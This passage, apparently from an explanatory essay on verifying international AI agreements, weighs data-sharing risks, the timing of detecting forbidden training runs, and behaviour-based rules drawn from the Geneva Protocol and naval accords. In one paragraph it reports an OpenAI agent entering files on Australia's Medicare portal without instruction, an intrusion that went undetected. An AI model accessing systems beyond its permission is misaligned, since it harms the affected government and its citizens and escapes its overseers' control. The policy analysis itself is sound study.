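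No AI agreement of this kind exists yet, so Daley's spiral is a forecast. Its most convincing part is the danger of combining data, because designers can limit what a device reports but can't control what else the reader knows. Daley may overestimate how much American companies would lose, since they already announce many of their data centres and satellites photograph the rest. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection does less harm to an open country because more about it is already public. Washington would probably learn more from the same report on a Chinese site, and Beijing might ask for something in return.

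Verifiers also need to find forbidden runs in time. Daley warns that a verifier who discovers one after training has finished and somebody has copied the model gets "information, not a warning". If a run takes 90 days, a quarterly report could arrive too late.

### Limits on behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to limit how a technology is used than to limit the technology itself. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. A gas attack would have been hard to hide from the soldiers it targeted. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships, without having to disclose how many ships they had or what the ships were for.

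A similar rule for AI might forbid a state's agents to enter another government's networks without permission. The victim could look for breaches in its own records, so no inspector would have to visit a foreign data centre. Nobody would have to prove intent either. OpenAI's agent would have broken the rule by opening the files on Australia's Medicare portal, even though nobody had told it to. The United States would have had to answer for the intrusion whether or not Australia believed the company's explanation.

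Other countries have to be able to see the behaviour, though. A rule that armed drones must stay ten kilometres from foreign warships would be easy to check with radar. The promise Bessent described, to keep a human involved in major military operations, also concerns behaviour, but other countries can't see whether anyone follows it.

The rule's main disadvantage, as Vaynman and Volpe admit, is that other states can respond only after the damage is done. How much this matters depends on the size of the first violation. Suppose each break-in gains the attacker 1 unit and does 2 units of harm to the victim, and the penalty for being caught is 5. The rule deters break-ins if the victim traces more than one in five of them, and when deterrence fails, the victim can recover and retaliate. Tracing that many may be difficult, since the Australian government's own systems did not detect the Medicare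 intrusion.

The threat of punishment is less likely to deter a surprise attack on a country's nuclear forces, because the victim might have little left to retaliate with. A state planning such an attack would also have every reason to obey the rules about drones and networks until the day it struck, so years of compliance would give its rivals very little evidence about the danger they fear most.
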